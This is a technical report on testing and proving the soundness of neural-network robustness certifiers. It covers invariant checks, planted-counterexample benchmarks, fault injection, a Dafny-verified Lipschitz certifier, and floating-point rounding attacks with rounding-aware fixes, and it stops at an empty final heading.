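Most programs can be tested easily by comparing their output with known answers. For robustness, the answers are known mainly for easy instances, where an attack finds a counterexample or an established verifier finds a proof. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks usually have no known answer for the hard instances, where neither happens. For this reason, Marabou's false results in 2023 went unpenalized.

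A better method also has the most to gain on the hard instances. In the MTL-IBP example, MN-BaB could not certify the 328 images in the gap, and the attacks could not break them. A new verifier that certifies 200 of them would raise certified accuracy by two points. An invalid bound that accepts the same 200 images would raise it by the same amount, and no existing record distinguishes the two cases.

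Developers also have more reason to investigate a bad result than a good one. If certified accuracy comes out 20 points below the published baseline, they assume the code has a bug and look for it, but they may publish a result two points above the baseline without the same search.

When people check disappointing results more carefully than good ones, the faults they miss are more likely to be ones that make results look better. As an invented example, suppose a program starts with ten faults that loosen its bounds and ten that make them invalid. The developer finds eight of the loosening faults but only two of the others, because the others make the results look better. The finished program then has two faults that loosen its bounds and eight that can cause false certificates.

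Most of the recorded faults were found through work outside normal training and evaluation, such as rewriting a certifier or planting counterexamples. Mao and colleagues write that the batch-normalisation problems "may only be discovered by carefully reading the implementations", which they consider infeasible for most researchers.

These few cases can't show how often ordinary monitoring catches a fault, because when a training curve does reveal one, the developer probably fixes it before releasing the code, and nobody records it. But ordinary monitoring missed the faults in GloRo and auto_LiRPA, and other people were already using that software.

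## Tests to run on the bound code

Developers can test a certifier by comparing its bounds with something known to be true. The fastest tests check relations that hold for every correct bound, so they can use random weights and run in milliseconds. Slower tests need an exact answer, a search for bad inputs, or a network with a planted flaw.

### Invariants

An invariant is a relation that correct code always satisfies. The simplest one here is that no neuron's lower limit exceeds its upper limit. In the gradient-check example, the code without the absolute value puts the lower limit at −0.8 and the upper limit at −1.2, so it fails the test. A neuron with weights of mixed sign can still pass, but about half the neurons in a random layer will fail.

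The next invariant is that at ε = 0, both limits must equal the output of an ordinary forward pass, apart from rounding, because the region is a single point. Checking this catches missing offsets, layers in the wrong order, and batch statistics that differ between the bounded network and the deployed one. It can also catch a wrong pooling stride. In the earlier pooling example, with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, the true margin is 1.95, but the code with the wrong stride computes 1.75. When all three inputs are zero, the correct and incorrect code both give 1.75, so the test needs random inputs.

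IBP bounds should also widen as ε grows, and a Lipschitz certificate that fails at one radius must fail at every larger one. CROWN bounds can tighten, because CROWN chooses between two lower lines at each ReLU and the choice can change with ε. For f(x) = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)) around x = −0.1, its lower bound is −0.4 at ε = 1 and rises to 0 at ε = 1.2. The true minimum is 0 at both radii, so both bounds are valid even though the test fails.

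A halved radius passes all three tests because the limits are still in the right order, meet at ε = 0, and widen with ε. A separate test of the input box can catch it. For a raw pixel value p, the test passes p − ε and p + ε through the deployed preprocessing and compares the results with the limits the certifier starts from. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the box should extend 0.127 on each side of the normalised pixel, not 0.031. The test must hard-code ε, because a value read from the certifier's settings could already be wrong.

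The bound for an image should not depend on which other images share its batch. Computing the bound once with the image alone and once with it in a batch of random images will show whether batch normalisation was left in training mode.

Natural images almost never produce ties, so testing them requires constructed inputs. If the two highest scores are equal, the margin is zero and the code must not issue a certificate at any positive ε. In a network without offsets, the all-zero input produces a tie between all classes. A partial tie, such as scores of 3, 3 and 1, needs a separate test, because code with a special case for all-equal scores could pass the all-zero test and still fail on a partial tie. Weights that a computer stores exactly, such as 0.5 and 0.25, prevent rounding from breaking the tie.

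### Rescaling as a test

Tobler and colleagues attacked GloRo by rescaling layers, which is also a good way to test the bound code. This rescaling leaves the scores unchanged, so the certificates should stay the same too. The general method is called metamorphic testing. The tester transforms an input into an equivalent one, and a different output indicates an error, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) describes this method for tools that verify ordinary programs. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) took a related approach to finished neural network verifiers, mutating both the network and the property under test.

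Powers of two work best as factors, because multiplying by them causes no rounding unless a number leaves the format's range. The scores then stay the same to the last bit, and so should the IBP bounds. Under the reconstruction given earlier, shrinking a layer by a factor of 2²⁰ exposes GloRo's normalisation bug, but a single halving does not. The test should shrink each layer in turn, because GloRo treats the last layer differently from the rest.

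Rescaling can't detect an error that scales with the weights. For example, three steps of power iteration on diag(2, 1) gave 1.37 instead of 2. If the matrix is halved to diag(1, 0.5), the same three steps give half of 1.37, and doubling the next layer's weights restores the same wrong product. Rescaling also doesn't apply across tanh or sigmoid layers, because halving their input doesn't halve their output.

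The underflow fault needs a separate assertion that the computed Lipschitz constant is positive whenever no layer is all zeros and no two rows of the last layer are equal. The test should include weights near the smallest positive number the floating-point format can store at full precision.

### Exact answers on small networks

On a small ReLU network, a test can compute the true minimum margin and check that the bound doesn't exceed it. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear once those states are fixed. For each on/off pattern, a linear-programming solver finds the minimum margin over the part of the box where that pattern occurs, and the smallest of these is the true minimum. Ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 patterns, few enough to test many random networks.

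The comparison has to be one-sided. A test that accepts any small difference would reject a valid bound 0.5 below the true minimum and might accept an invalid bound 0.001 above it.

A loose bound can still hide a fault. The two-input network from the start had a true minimum margin of 0.8 at ε = 0.1, and IBP with the merged last layer gave 0.6. If the code mistakenly halves the radius, the first hidden neuron is at least 1.0, the second is at most 0.2, and the bound comes out at 0.8. This equals the true minimum, so the test passes despite the error.

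A better place to look for this fault is a single linear layer, because IBP is exact there. For a margin w·x + b, the minimum over the box is

> w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

and the code should return this value, apart from rounding. The value of the first hidden neuron before its ReLU has a true minimum of 0.9, while the halved radius gives 1.0. Tests of each layer type can therefore demand equality wherever the rule is exact, and tests of whole networks can demand only that the bound lies on the safe side. The layer tests should cover unusual settings too, including strides that differ from the kernel size.

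The corresponding reference for a Lipschitz certificate is a full singular value decomposition, which gives all of a matrix's stretch factors, the largest being the spectral norm. The certifier's norm must be at least this large, so the estimate of 1.37 for diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, clearly fails. A converged power iteration may fall short only in the last digits. The test can allow for that with a small tolerance, but the certifier still needs a proper upper bound before it issues certificates.

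Convolutional layers are harder to test this way because their weights are stored as a small kernel, while the layer's norm is that of the much larger matrix that maps a whole image to a whole output. Decomposing the kernel can underestimate this norm. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1), written as a matrix with one row, has norm √2. Sliding it along a long constant signal doubles nearly every value, so the norm of the convolution approaches 2.

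For a 3-channel image of 32 × 32 pixels and 32 output channels of the same size, the full matrix has about 100 million entries and takes up 400 MB in 32-bit precision. For an 8 × 8 image, it has fewer than 400,000 entries. You can test the code on the smaller image, but you can't use the resulting constant for the larger one, because the norm depends on the image size.

### Sampling points in the region

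Exact bounds are unavailable for a network of realistic size, but valid bounds must still contain the neuron values produced by every point in the region. A containment test picks a point within ε of the input, runs the network on it, and checks that every neuron's value lies within its bounds. A single value outside them proves that the bounds are invalid, and the first layer with a violation is usually where the error arises.

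At least one verification tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, checks its own abstract bounds against sampled concrete executions to detect unsoundness in its implementation (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A concrete execution is an ordinary run on one input, and the abstract bounds are the limits for the whole region. The method comes from a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui. A violation at any neuron is enough to reveal a fault, so the check can find one even on an input that is in fact robust.

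A test should vary the input regions as well as the points inside them, because a rule can be correct for an interval above zero and wrong for one that crosses it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), which searches for new bound rules, samples both. It uses the samples to estimate how unsound a candidate rule is and a proof tool to decide whether the rule is sound. Using a proof tool for that decision is sensible because passing a sampling test proves very little when the input has many dimensions.

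A linear margin with equal weights shows why. Let the input have n pixels, each with weight w > 0, and let a random point change each pixel independently by an amount δᵢ between −ε and ε. The largest possible drop in the margin is nwε. Code with a halved radius allows for a drop of only nwε/2, so a random point exposes it only if

> (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n < −ε/2.

The average change has to reach half its extreme value, but the changes mostly cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of independent bounded quantities is to stray far from its expected value. Here each quantity has a range of 2ε and the average must stray by ε/2, so the probability is at most

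> exp(−2n(ε/2)² / (2ε)²) = exp(−n/8).

For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is e^(−98), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

| Number of inputs | Chance that one random point exposes the halved radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | about 1 in 405 |
| 784 | below e^(−98) |

A typical random point in the 784-pixel box moves the margin by only about 2% of the worst-case amount. The best of a thousand points reaches about 7%, so a thousand samples would catch the error only if the code used less than about 7% of the correct radius. Sampling corners of the box, where each pixel changes by exactly ε or −ε, doesn't help, because the same inequality applies. Unequal weights make the problem somewhat easier, but with normally distributed weights the limit is still around e^(−62).

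Sampling is therefore useful on networks with a handful of inputs, and for gross errors on larger ones.

### Attacks that compare numbers

A gradient step can catch errors in the bound that random points miss. In the linear example, the slope of the margin is w for every pixel, so lowering each pixel by ε reaches the worst corner, where the margin is nwε below its starting value. This test takes one forward and one backward pass, and it detects the halved radius. It would detect a radius that was 1% too small just as well.

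A ReLU network's slopes vary with the input, so the test needs PGD from several starting points. It should compare the lowest margin found with the bound, because a bound can be invalid even when no input is misclassified. If the one-input example had an offset of 3, its margin would be 3 − |x|. Around x = 0.5 with ε = 1, the true minimum would be 1.5, and the halved radius would give a bound of 2.0. No input in that range would be misclassified, but an attack that reached x = 1.5 would find a margin of 1.5 and prove the bound invalid. The same attack can target a neuron inside the network by searching for the input that pushes its value furthest past its limits.

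An attack can miss the fault if it stops at a poor local minimum, or if the valid bound is so loose that even the faulty one lies below the true minimum. It also misses any mistake it shares with the certifier, such as an incorrect input box taken from the same preprocessing code. At least one attack in the suite should therefore start from the raw image, change it by ε in pixel units, and run the model as users will.

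A small violation may mean that the bound is wrong or only that the arithmetic is imprecise. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing this tolerance changes the problem, because a property that holds over the original region can fail over a slightly larger one. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but the organisers could not use its counterexample to penalise another tool that claimed a proof.

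A test suite can use the same rule, so that clear violations fail the build and a person inspects tiny ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a bound on a network's full-precision output need not bound the output that the deployed floating-point network computes. If the resulting violation is within the test's tolerance, the test won't detect it.

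### Planted counterexamples

An attack can test a verifier only on inputs where the attack succeeds. SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests verifiers on some inputs where attacks fail. It uses networks trained to have counterexamples that the testers already know.

For each of its 26 networks, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels from two classes. For ten of them they also chose a counterexample close to a random corner of the box, with every coordinate changed by between 98% and 100% of ε. The other ten are regular instances without a planted counterexample, so a developer can't simply assume that every instance is false. They then trained the network on the sum of two losses. The first, for each planted counterexample, is

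> max(0, score of the correct class − score of the planted wrong class + 0.01).

This loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training stops increasing the lead. Ordinary cross-entropy would keep increasing it, which makes the counterexample easier for an attack to find. In an ablation on four settings, networks trained without this cap had on average between 0 and 1.2 hidden counterexamples out of ten, compared with between 5.8 and 10 with the cap.

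The second loss is adversarial training, which runs PGD on all 20 inputs and trains the network to classify the resulting points correctly. It conflicts with the first loss, and training on each new attack point tended to undo the robustness gained on earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept a sliding window of the points from the last 300 passes through the data and averaged the loss over these points. A window of one or ten points produced no hidden counterexamples.

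After training, they kept only the 206 counterexamples that their strongest attacks had missed, and gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. Any "verified" answer on these instances is false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran in two modes, one that splits the problem at activations and one that splits the input region. The table lists every network on which a verifier returned a false "verified" answer.

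| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN (activation / input) | NeuralSAT (activation / input) | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Pooling, ε = 0.5, 1 channel | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 1 channel | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 3 channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

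The paper gives these results as percentages, so the first pooling network appears as 100% from a single instance. The second pooling network is much stronger evidence. The pooling failures come from the stride fault in auto_LiRPA that both verifiers inherited.

Verifying none of the false instances is little evidence of soundness if a tool also verified none of the regular ones, because a program that always answers "unknown" would have the same record. This applies to PyRAT and Marabou on the pooling networks, and to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the tanh networks and the transformers. The evidence is stronger on the networks with one convolutional layer, where α,β-CROWN verified 45% of the regular instances when splitting at activations and none of the false ones.

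The benchmark's inputs are synthetic and contain 10, 25 or 75 numbers. Zhou and colleagues kept the networks small because a verifier may time out on larger ones before it reaches the faulty code. They compare this approach to fuzzing, which tests software with artificial inputs designed to make it fail. But the benchmark would miss a fault that appears only in a large network or in a layer type it lacks. The counterexamples are also hidden only from current attacks, and new attacks could find some of them and make those useless for testing.

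A training-time certifier based on IBP would probably pass trivially, because its bounds are likely too loose to certify anything on adversarially trained networks like these. Its developers could instead plant counterexamples in networks that IBP can partly certify, but nobody has shown that the training method works on those networks.

Planted counterexamples also can't show whether a verifier wrongly rejects robust inputs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests for this error using VeriStress-GT, which generates instances whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument and whose difficulty the tester can control. Because the labels don't depend on any verifier, they can be used to check a verifier's answers on hard instances too.

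### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

A passing test suite may be good evidence that the code is correct, or the tests may be too weak to detect its bugs. Fault injection tells these cases apart. The developer puts a known bug into the code and checks that at least one test catches it. In ordinary software this technique is called mutation testing, and the inserted bugs imitate common programming mistakes.

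*ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing certifiers in a form that a program can check. Its evaluation includes a useful list of such mistakes for bound code: replacing + with − or max with min, swapping a lower limit for an upper one, calling a different function with the same signature, and reading a value from the wrong layer. The checker detected the unsoundness for every operation, usually in less than a second for the simple ones. It searches symbolically for a counterexample to the rule, so this result doesn't carry over to a suite based on sampling, but the same substitutions can be used to test any suite.

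Zhou and colleagues injected two kinds of fault into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which they ran in input-splitting mode on the four networks with one convolutional layer. The first fault reduced ε and moved the inner layers' bounds towards those layers' values at the unperturbed input, all by the same fraction. The benchmark exposed the fault only when that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. The verifiers accepted every false instance only when it reached 31% to 75%.

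These thresholds are surprisingly high. Every planted counterexample lies at 98% of ε or beyond, so reducing ε by 3% puts it outside the region. The verifier could then issue a false certificate, but its bounds are too loose to prove anything until the region is much smaller. The second fault randomly dropped some of the subproblems created by splitting. The benchmark detected it only once between 38% and 45% were missing, so a verifier that lost a third of its subproblems would have passed on all four networks.

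The faults described in this report make a reasonable starting set for a developer's own suite:

| Injected fault | Cheapest test that should catch it | A test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| No absolute value in the radius rule | Lower limit at or below upper | Equality at ε = 0 |
| Radius halved inside a linear layer | Exact minimum of a linear margin | Random points in 784 dimensions |
| ε not converted to normalised units | Input box against raw pixels | Attack that reuses the certifier's box |
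| Pooling stride set to the kernel size | Equality at ε = 0 on random inputs | The same test on an all-zero input |
| Power iteration stopped early | Singular value decomposition | Rescaling |
| Constant added in the normalisation | Rescaling by 2²⁰ | Decomposition of layers with norm near 1 |
| Ties masked by value | Inputs with tied scores | Any test on natural images only |

If code with a fault from the left column passes every test in the suite, the developer knows which test to add. Each test in the middle column should also pass on the correct code, or people will learn to ignore it.

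### A suite for continuous integration

Continuous integration runs a set of tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. For a certifier, most of the set can run on small random networks and should finish quickly:

```
for each random small ReLU network, image x and radius eps:
    assert input box == preprocess(x - eps) to preprocess(x + eps)
    assert lower <= upper at every neuron
    assert bounds at eps = 0 equal the forward pass
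    assert bounds for x do not depend on the rest of the batch
    assert bounds stay the same after rescaling by 2^20
    assert margin bound <= exact minimum margin
    assert margin bound <= lowest margin PGD finds from x
    for a Lipschitz certifier:
        assert norm bound >= largest singular value, for each layer
for each input with tied top scores:
    assert no certificate at any positive eps
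```

The equalities need a small allowance for rounding. The suite should draw new random networks on each run and record the seed so that developers can reproduce failures. It should call the function that issues certificates, with production settings, because testing the training version doesn't check a separate evaluation routine. A surrogate loss will fail some of these assertions by design, but its parts should pass wherever they are documented as valid bounds.

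The slower tests can run overnight or before a release. These include attacks on real images with the full model, the tests with deliberate faults, and SoundnessBench for any program whose bounds are tight enough to verify some of the benchmark's regular instances.

Verifier bugs are easier to track and correct on small networks (*DelBugV*, 2023), so a large network that triggers a failure should be made smaller. The DelBugV tool does this step by step while keeping the failure reproducible. The reduced case should then stay in the test suite permanently, to catch the bug if someone reintroduces it.

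## Machine-checked certifiers and the arithmetic they assume

In a machine-checked proof, a program checks each logical step between the code and the claim, so the proof covers every case its specification describes, not only the networks and inputs that someone thinks to test. Tobler and colleagues produced such a proof for their replacement of GloRo's certification code. They wrote the replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each function has a contract, and the verifier rejects the function unless it can prove that the contract always holds.

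A Lipschitz certifier is a good candidate for machine-checked proof because it is short. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it. Complete verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says that proving them correct is often intractable.

### What the contract promises

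The Dafny program has two stages. The first runs once per network and computes a Lipschitz constant for the margin between each pair of classes. The second takes a vector of scores, a radius e and those constants, and returns yes or no.

The second stage's contract applies only when the answer is yes. In that case, for any network N and input v such that N produces these scores at v and the constants are valid for N, every input within e of v gets the same predicted class as v. The contract covers all such networks because the function is not given the network or the input. The scores are all it needs to know about v, since a global constant is valid at every input.

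The first stage's contract requires that, between any two inputs, the margin between two classes changes by at most the computed constant times the distance between the inputs. The code computes this constant by multiplying the layers' norm bounds together, starting from the last layer. For Dafny to verify the code, the programmers must state a property that holds after every multiplication, which here is that the running product is a valid constant for the part of the network covered so far. They prove separately that adding a layer in front keeps this true.

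These contracts exclude all three GloRo faults. An unconverged norm estimate does not satisfy the contract, which requires an upper bound. The tie fault is excluded because the code must compare the leading class with every other position in the vector, so scores of 3, 3 and 1 give a margin of zero and the code does not certify the input. Underflow can't occur because Dafny's real numbers compile to exact fractions of any length.

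The proof takes three mathematical facts as axioms. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The other two concern the spectral norm: multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the norm, and the norm never exceeds the square root of the sum of the squared entries. All three are textbook results, so the risk is a mistake in how they are stated, which a reader can check.

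The program also needs square roots, which fractions usually can't express exactly. It uses Heron's method, which starts above the root of x and repeatedly replaces r with (r + x/r)/2. The result never drops below the true root, so stopping early is safe. The code stops once a step lowers r by 10⁻¹¹ or less. This explains why it returned a very loose constant of 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for the network with the smallest weights. For that network, r starts at 1 and halves at each step until the code stops at 2⁻³⁷, or 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

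### Gram iteration

GloRo's power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose:

> M₀ = M, and Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ

Each step squares the spectral norm. After n steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then takes n successive square roots to undo the squaring. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound for any n.

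For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, the method gives these values. The last column shows the radius a certifier would accept for a margin of 1. The true radius for that margin is 0.5.

| Steps | Matrix | Frobenius norm | Bound on the norm | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diag(2, 1) | 2.236 | 2.236 | 0.447 |
| 1 | diag(4, 1) | 4.123 | 2.031 | 0.492 |
| 2 | diag(16, 1) | 16.031 | 2.001 | 0.4998 |

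Stopping early makes the certified radius too small. With power iteration, stopping after three steps gave a radius of 0.73.

The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest stretch factor dominate the others. If the stretch factors are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the bound after n steps is

> (σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p = 2ⁿ⁺¹.

The worst case is a matrix whose factors are all equal. For a layer with 128 equal factors, the bound starts out 11 times too large, but after 12 steps it is only 0.06% too large. With 65,536 equal factors, it is still only 0.14% too large after 12 steps. Power iteration, by contrast, can need thousands of steps when the factors are nearly equal.

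The drawback is that each step multiplies two whole matrices, while power iteration multiplies a matrix by a vector. For a layer with 65,536 inputs and 65,536 outputs, the product would have 4.3 billion entries.

The matrix entries would also grow enormously, so the Dafny program divides by a Frobenius bound at every step and truncates each entry to 16 decimal places. Truncation changes the norm slightly and could push the result below the true value, so the program computes the matrix of removed digits, bounds its norm, and adds that to the running bound.

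### What the proof costs

Tobler and colleagues compared their certifier with GloRo's code on three networks they had trained with GloRo's robust training method. The certified share includes every image whose prediction is certified, even if the prediction is wrong.

| Network and ε | Certified share, Dafny | Certified share, GloRo | Certified accuracy, Dafny | Time to compute constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
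| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The proof lowers certified robustness by at most 0.3 percentage points here. There is little left to gain on MNIST, where attacks show that true robustness is at most about 97.5%. Once the constants are computed, checking one output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing it. The 19 hours are spent multiplying large matrices in exact fractions for the CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs.

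The restriction on network type is a far greater limitation. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, and its CIFAR-10 network reaches 57.7% accuracy. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% as the best certified accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at the same radius using unverified code and more advanced architectures. Someone who needs a classifier for photographs must choose between a proved certified accuracy of 36% and an unproved one of 78%. I expect most people to choose the second and check it in other ways.

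The contract also doesn't cover some errors. It treats e as a plain number in the network's own input units, so the proof doesn't rule out a user forgetting to convert ε after normalising the images. It starts from matrices already in memory, so a faulty export can still produce a certificate for the wrong network. And it defines the network's output in exact real arithmetic, which no deployed network uses.

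### Attacks that use rounding

Float32 arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits and rounds after every operation. Rounding can make a certificate false both when the network runs and when the certifier computes its answer.

Murray credits Jia and Rinard with first showing the effect in the running network. They attacked complete verifiers by searching for inputs that lie almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. A complete verifier is exact, so it leaves no margin for rounding error there, and a tiny error can put the network on the other side. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger, an input that changes the network's behaviour even though a complete verifier certifies robustness under its own model of arithmetic. Szász and colleagues used the computing environment as the trigger, such as the precision or the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the same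 certified weights can behave differently on two machines.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein exploited rounding in the certifier's arithmetic. The rounding made the computed radius larger than the correct one, and they found adversarial examples between the two radii. Exact fractions protect the Dafny certifier from this attack, but not from rounding inside the network.

A Lipschitz certifier usually understates robustness, possibly by enough to cover the error from that second kind of rounding, so it was not known whether the rounding mattered for such a certifier. Murray, who also worked on the Dafny certifier, tested this on that certifier's three networks.

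The first search asked only whether any counterexample exists. It starts from a test image, crosses the decision boundary with a standard attack, and bisects the line back towards the image. It stops at a pair of points on which the certifier and the running network disagree. Murray collected 30 such pairs per network and confirmed every one in exact arithmetic. Their radii depend on the precision of the format:

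| Format | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| float16 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

So the slack does not make the certificates sound. But a change of a millionth doesn't matter in practice, so the next search tested realistic cases. Both images had to be ordinary 8-bit images, the first came from the test set, and ε had its standard value. For each certified image, an attack with 200 steps and five restarts looked for another image within ε that the float32 network classifies differently. It found none on any of the three networks. An attack can miss counterexamples, but Murray also explains that they should be rare because these networks make tiny rounding errors and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

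### Making the rounding errors large

An adversary who chooses the weights can change that. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then subtracted its contribution from the scores. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost completely, and offsets don't affect a Lipschitz constant. In float32, the large values cause large rounding errors that the subtraction doesn't remove.

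The two-input network used throughout shows how this works. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its scores are f_A = h₁ + h₂ and f_B = 2h₂, and its margin constant L is 2. Suppose we add one million to both hidden neurons and subtract two million from both scores. Float32 can store only multiples of 1/16 near one million and multiples of 1/8 near two million.

| Input | Exact scores, A and B | float32 scores, A and B | float32 prediction |
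|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.1) | 1.2 and 1.4 | 1.25 and 1.375 | B |
| (0.6, −0.05) | 1.2 and 1.3 | 1.25 and 1.25 | A, by the tie rule |

At the first input, with ε = 0.06, the float32 margin is 0.125 and εL is 0.12, so the check passes. But the running network puts the second input, which is 0.05 away, in class A, so the certificate is false. It would be true in exact arithmetic, because the decision boundary is 0.1 from the first input.

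On the real networks, the constant ranged from one to four million and reduced accuracy by less than two points. The MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%.

| Network | Certificates that the attack refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower limits. All the pairs are ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii. These networks have offsets, which the Dafny contract doesn't cover, so Tobler and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to them. The counterexamples at tiny radii come from networks that meet every condition of the contract except its assumption of exact arithmetic.

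Like the rescaling attack on GloRo, this attack requires a user to certify a stranger's model. But it is harder to dismiss because it works against a certifier whose code has no bug.

### A check that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix the problem. In the example, a hidden value just below 1,000,000.59375 rounds down and one just above it rounds up, so the stored value jumps by 1/16. The two inputs that cause the jump can be as close together as we like, which means the change in output per unit of input has no limit. (float32 inputs near 0.6 are at least 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which technically caps the ratio at about a million, but no certificate could survive a constant that large.)

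Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. The argument goes from the float32 margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at any other input within ε, and finally to the float32 margin there. The first and last moves each cost a rounding error, and the middle one costs εL. The new check is

> float32 margin at x − εL − (E_x + E_ball) > 0,

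where E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x and E_ball bounds it for every input within ε.

To get these terms, the certifier follows the worst possible error D through the network, from zero at the input:

> D after the layer = α × (D before the layer) + β

The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, because the layer can amplify incoming errors just as it can any other change in its input. The term β is the new error the layer introduces, and it grows with the magnitudes of the layer's inputs and offsets. The certifier must also show that no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold, because the error formulas fail if one does.

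For the small network without the million, the two error terms add up to less than 0.000002, so almost nothing changes. With it, they add up to about 2.3, and the check rejects the input. This bound is very cautious, since E_x allows for an error of about 1.16 in the margin at the first input, where the actual error is 0.075. But any allowance above 0.005 would have rejected the false certificate.

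Murray's implementation rejected every counterexample from both searches. On the three networks with the added constants, it certified nothing at the standard radii.

### The price on ordinary networks

The extra terms also make the certifier reject some inputs that are robust. Murray measured the resulting loss of certified accuracy on six networks, including one for HIGGS, a particle-physics task with 28 inputs, and two for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The figures below are certified accuracies.

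| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Sound for float32 | Sound, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certified accuracy, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than one percentage point. The difference comes from the inputs, because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, while the robustness allowance εL grows with ε. The input norm is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST, so on CIFAR-10 the rounding terms are slightly larger than the allowance.

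The last column uses a second run of the network in float64, which stores every float32 weight exactly and makes far smaller errors. Comparing the two runs at x gives the actual error there, and the float64 run also gives the actual size of the numbers inside the network. These measurements replace worst-case estimates. The bound remains valid because it includes the float64 run's own worst-case error. On CIFAR-10, this recovers over half the loss and raises the time per image from 5.7 to 14.3 milliseconds.

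If slower inference is acceptable, a simpler remedy is to deploy the network in float64. In that format, the sound check, which accounts for rounding, certified exactly the same inputs as the check that ignores it.

Murray also made the Dafny program's precomputation much faster by running the matrix products of Gram iteration in float64 and adding a bound on their rounding error. Computing the constants for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, though on a newer laptop, and each layer's norm bound agreed with the exact-fraction version to about ten significant digits. Part of the speedup comes from multiplying in whichever order gives the smaller matrix.

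ERAN is the only other public tool that Murray found to be sound for floating point on networks of this size. Its GPU component, GPUPoly, propagates DeepPoly bounds and widens them at each multiplication to account for rounding. In its float32 mode it certified 90.46% on MNIST but at most 0.02% on the other four image networks. Murray suspected that the tool's own float32 arithmetic caused the low results, and patched it to compute in float64 while still accounting for rounding in the network's float32 multiplications. The patched version certified 3.00% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.26% when it made no allowance for rounding.

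That comparison favours ERAN, because the patched version underestimates the rounding error in additions and ERAN had to cover only a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. ERAN's allowances for rounding error compound with every multiplication in the analysis, whereas the Lipschitz check subtracts a single amount from the margin at the end. This suggests that a cruder bound can be the better choice once rounding error is taken into account.

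### What remains unproved

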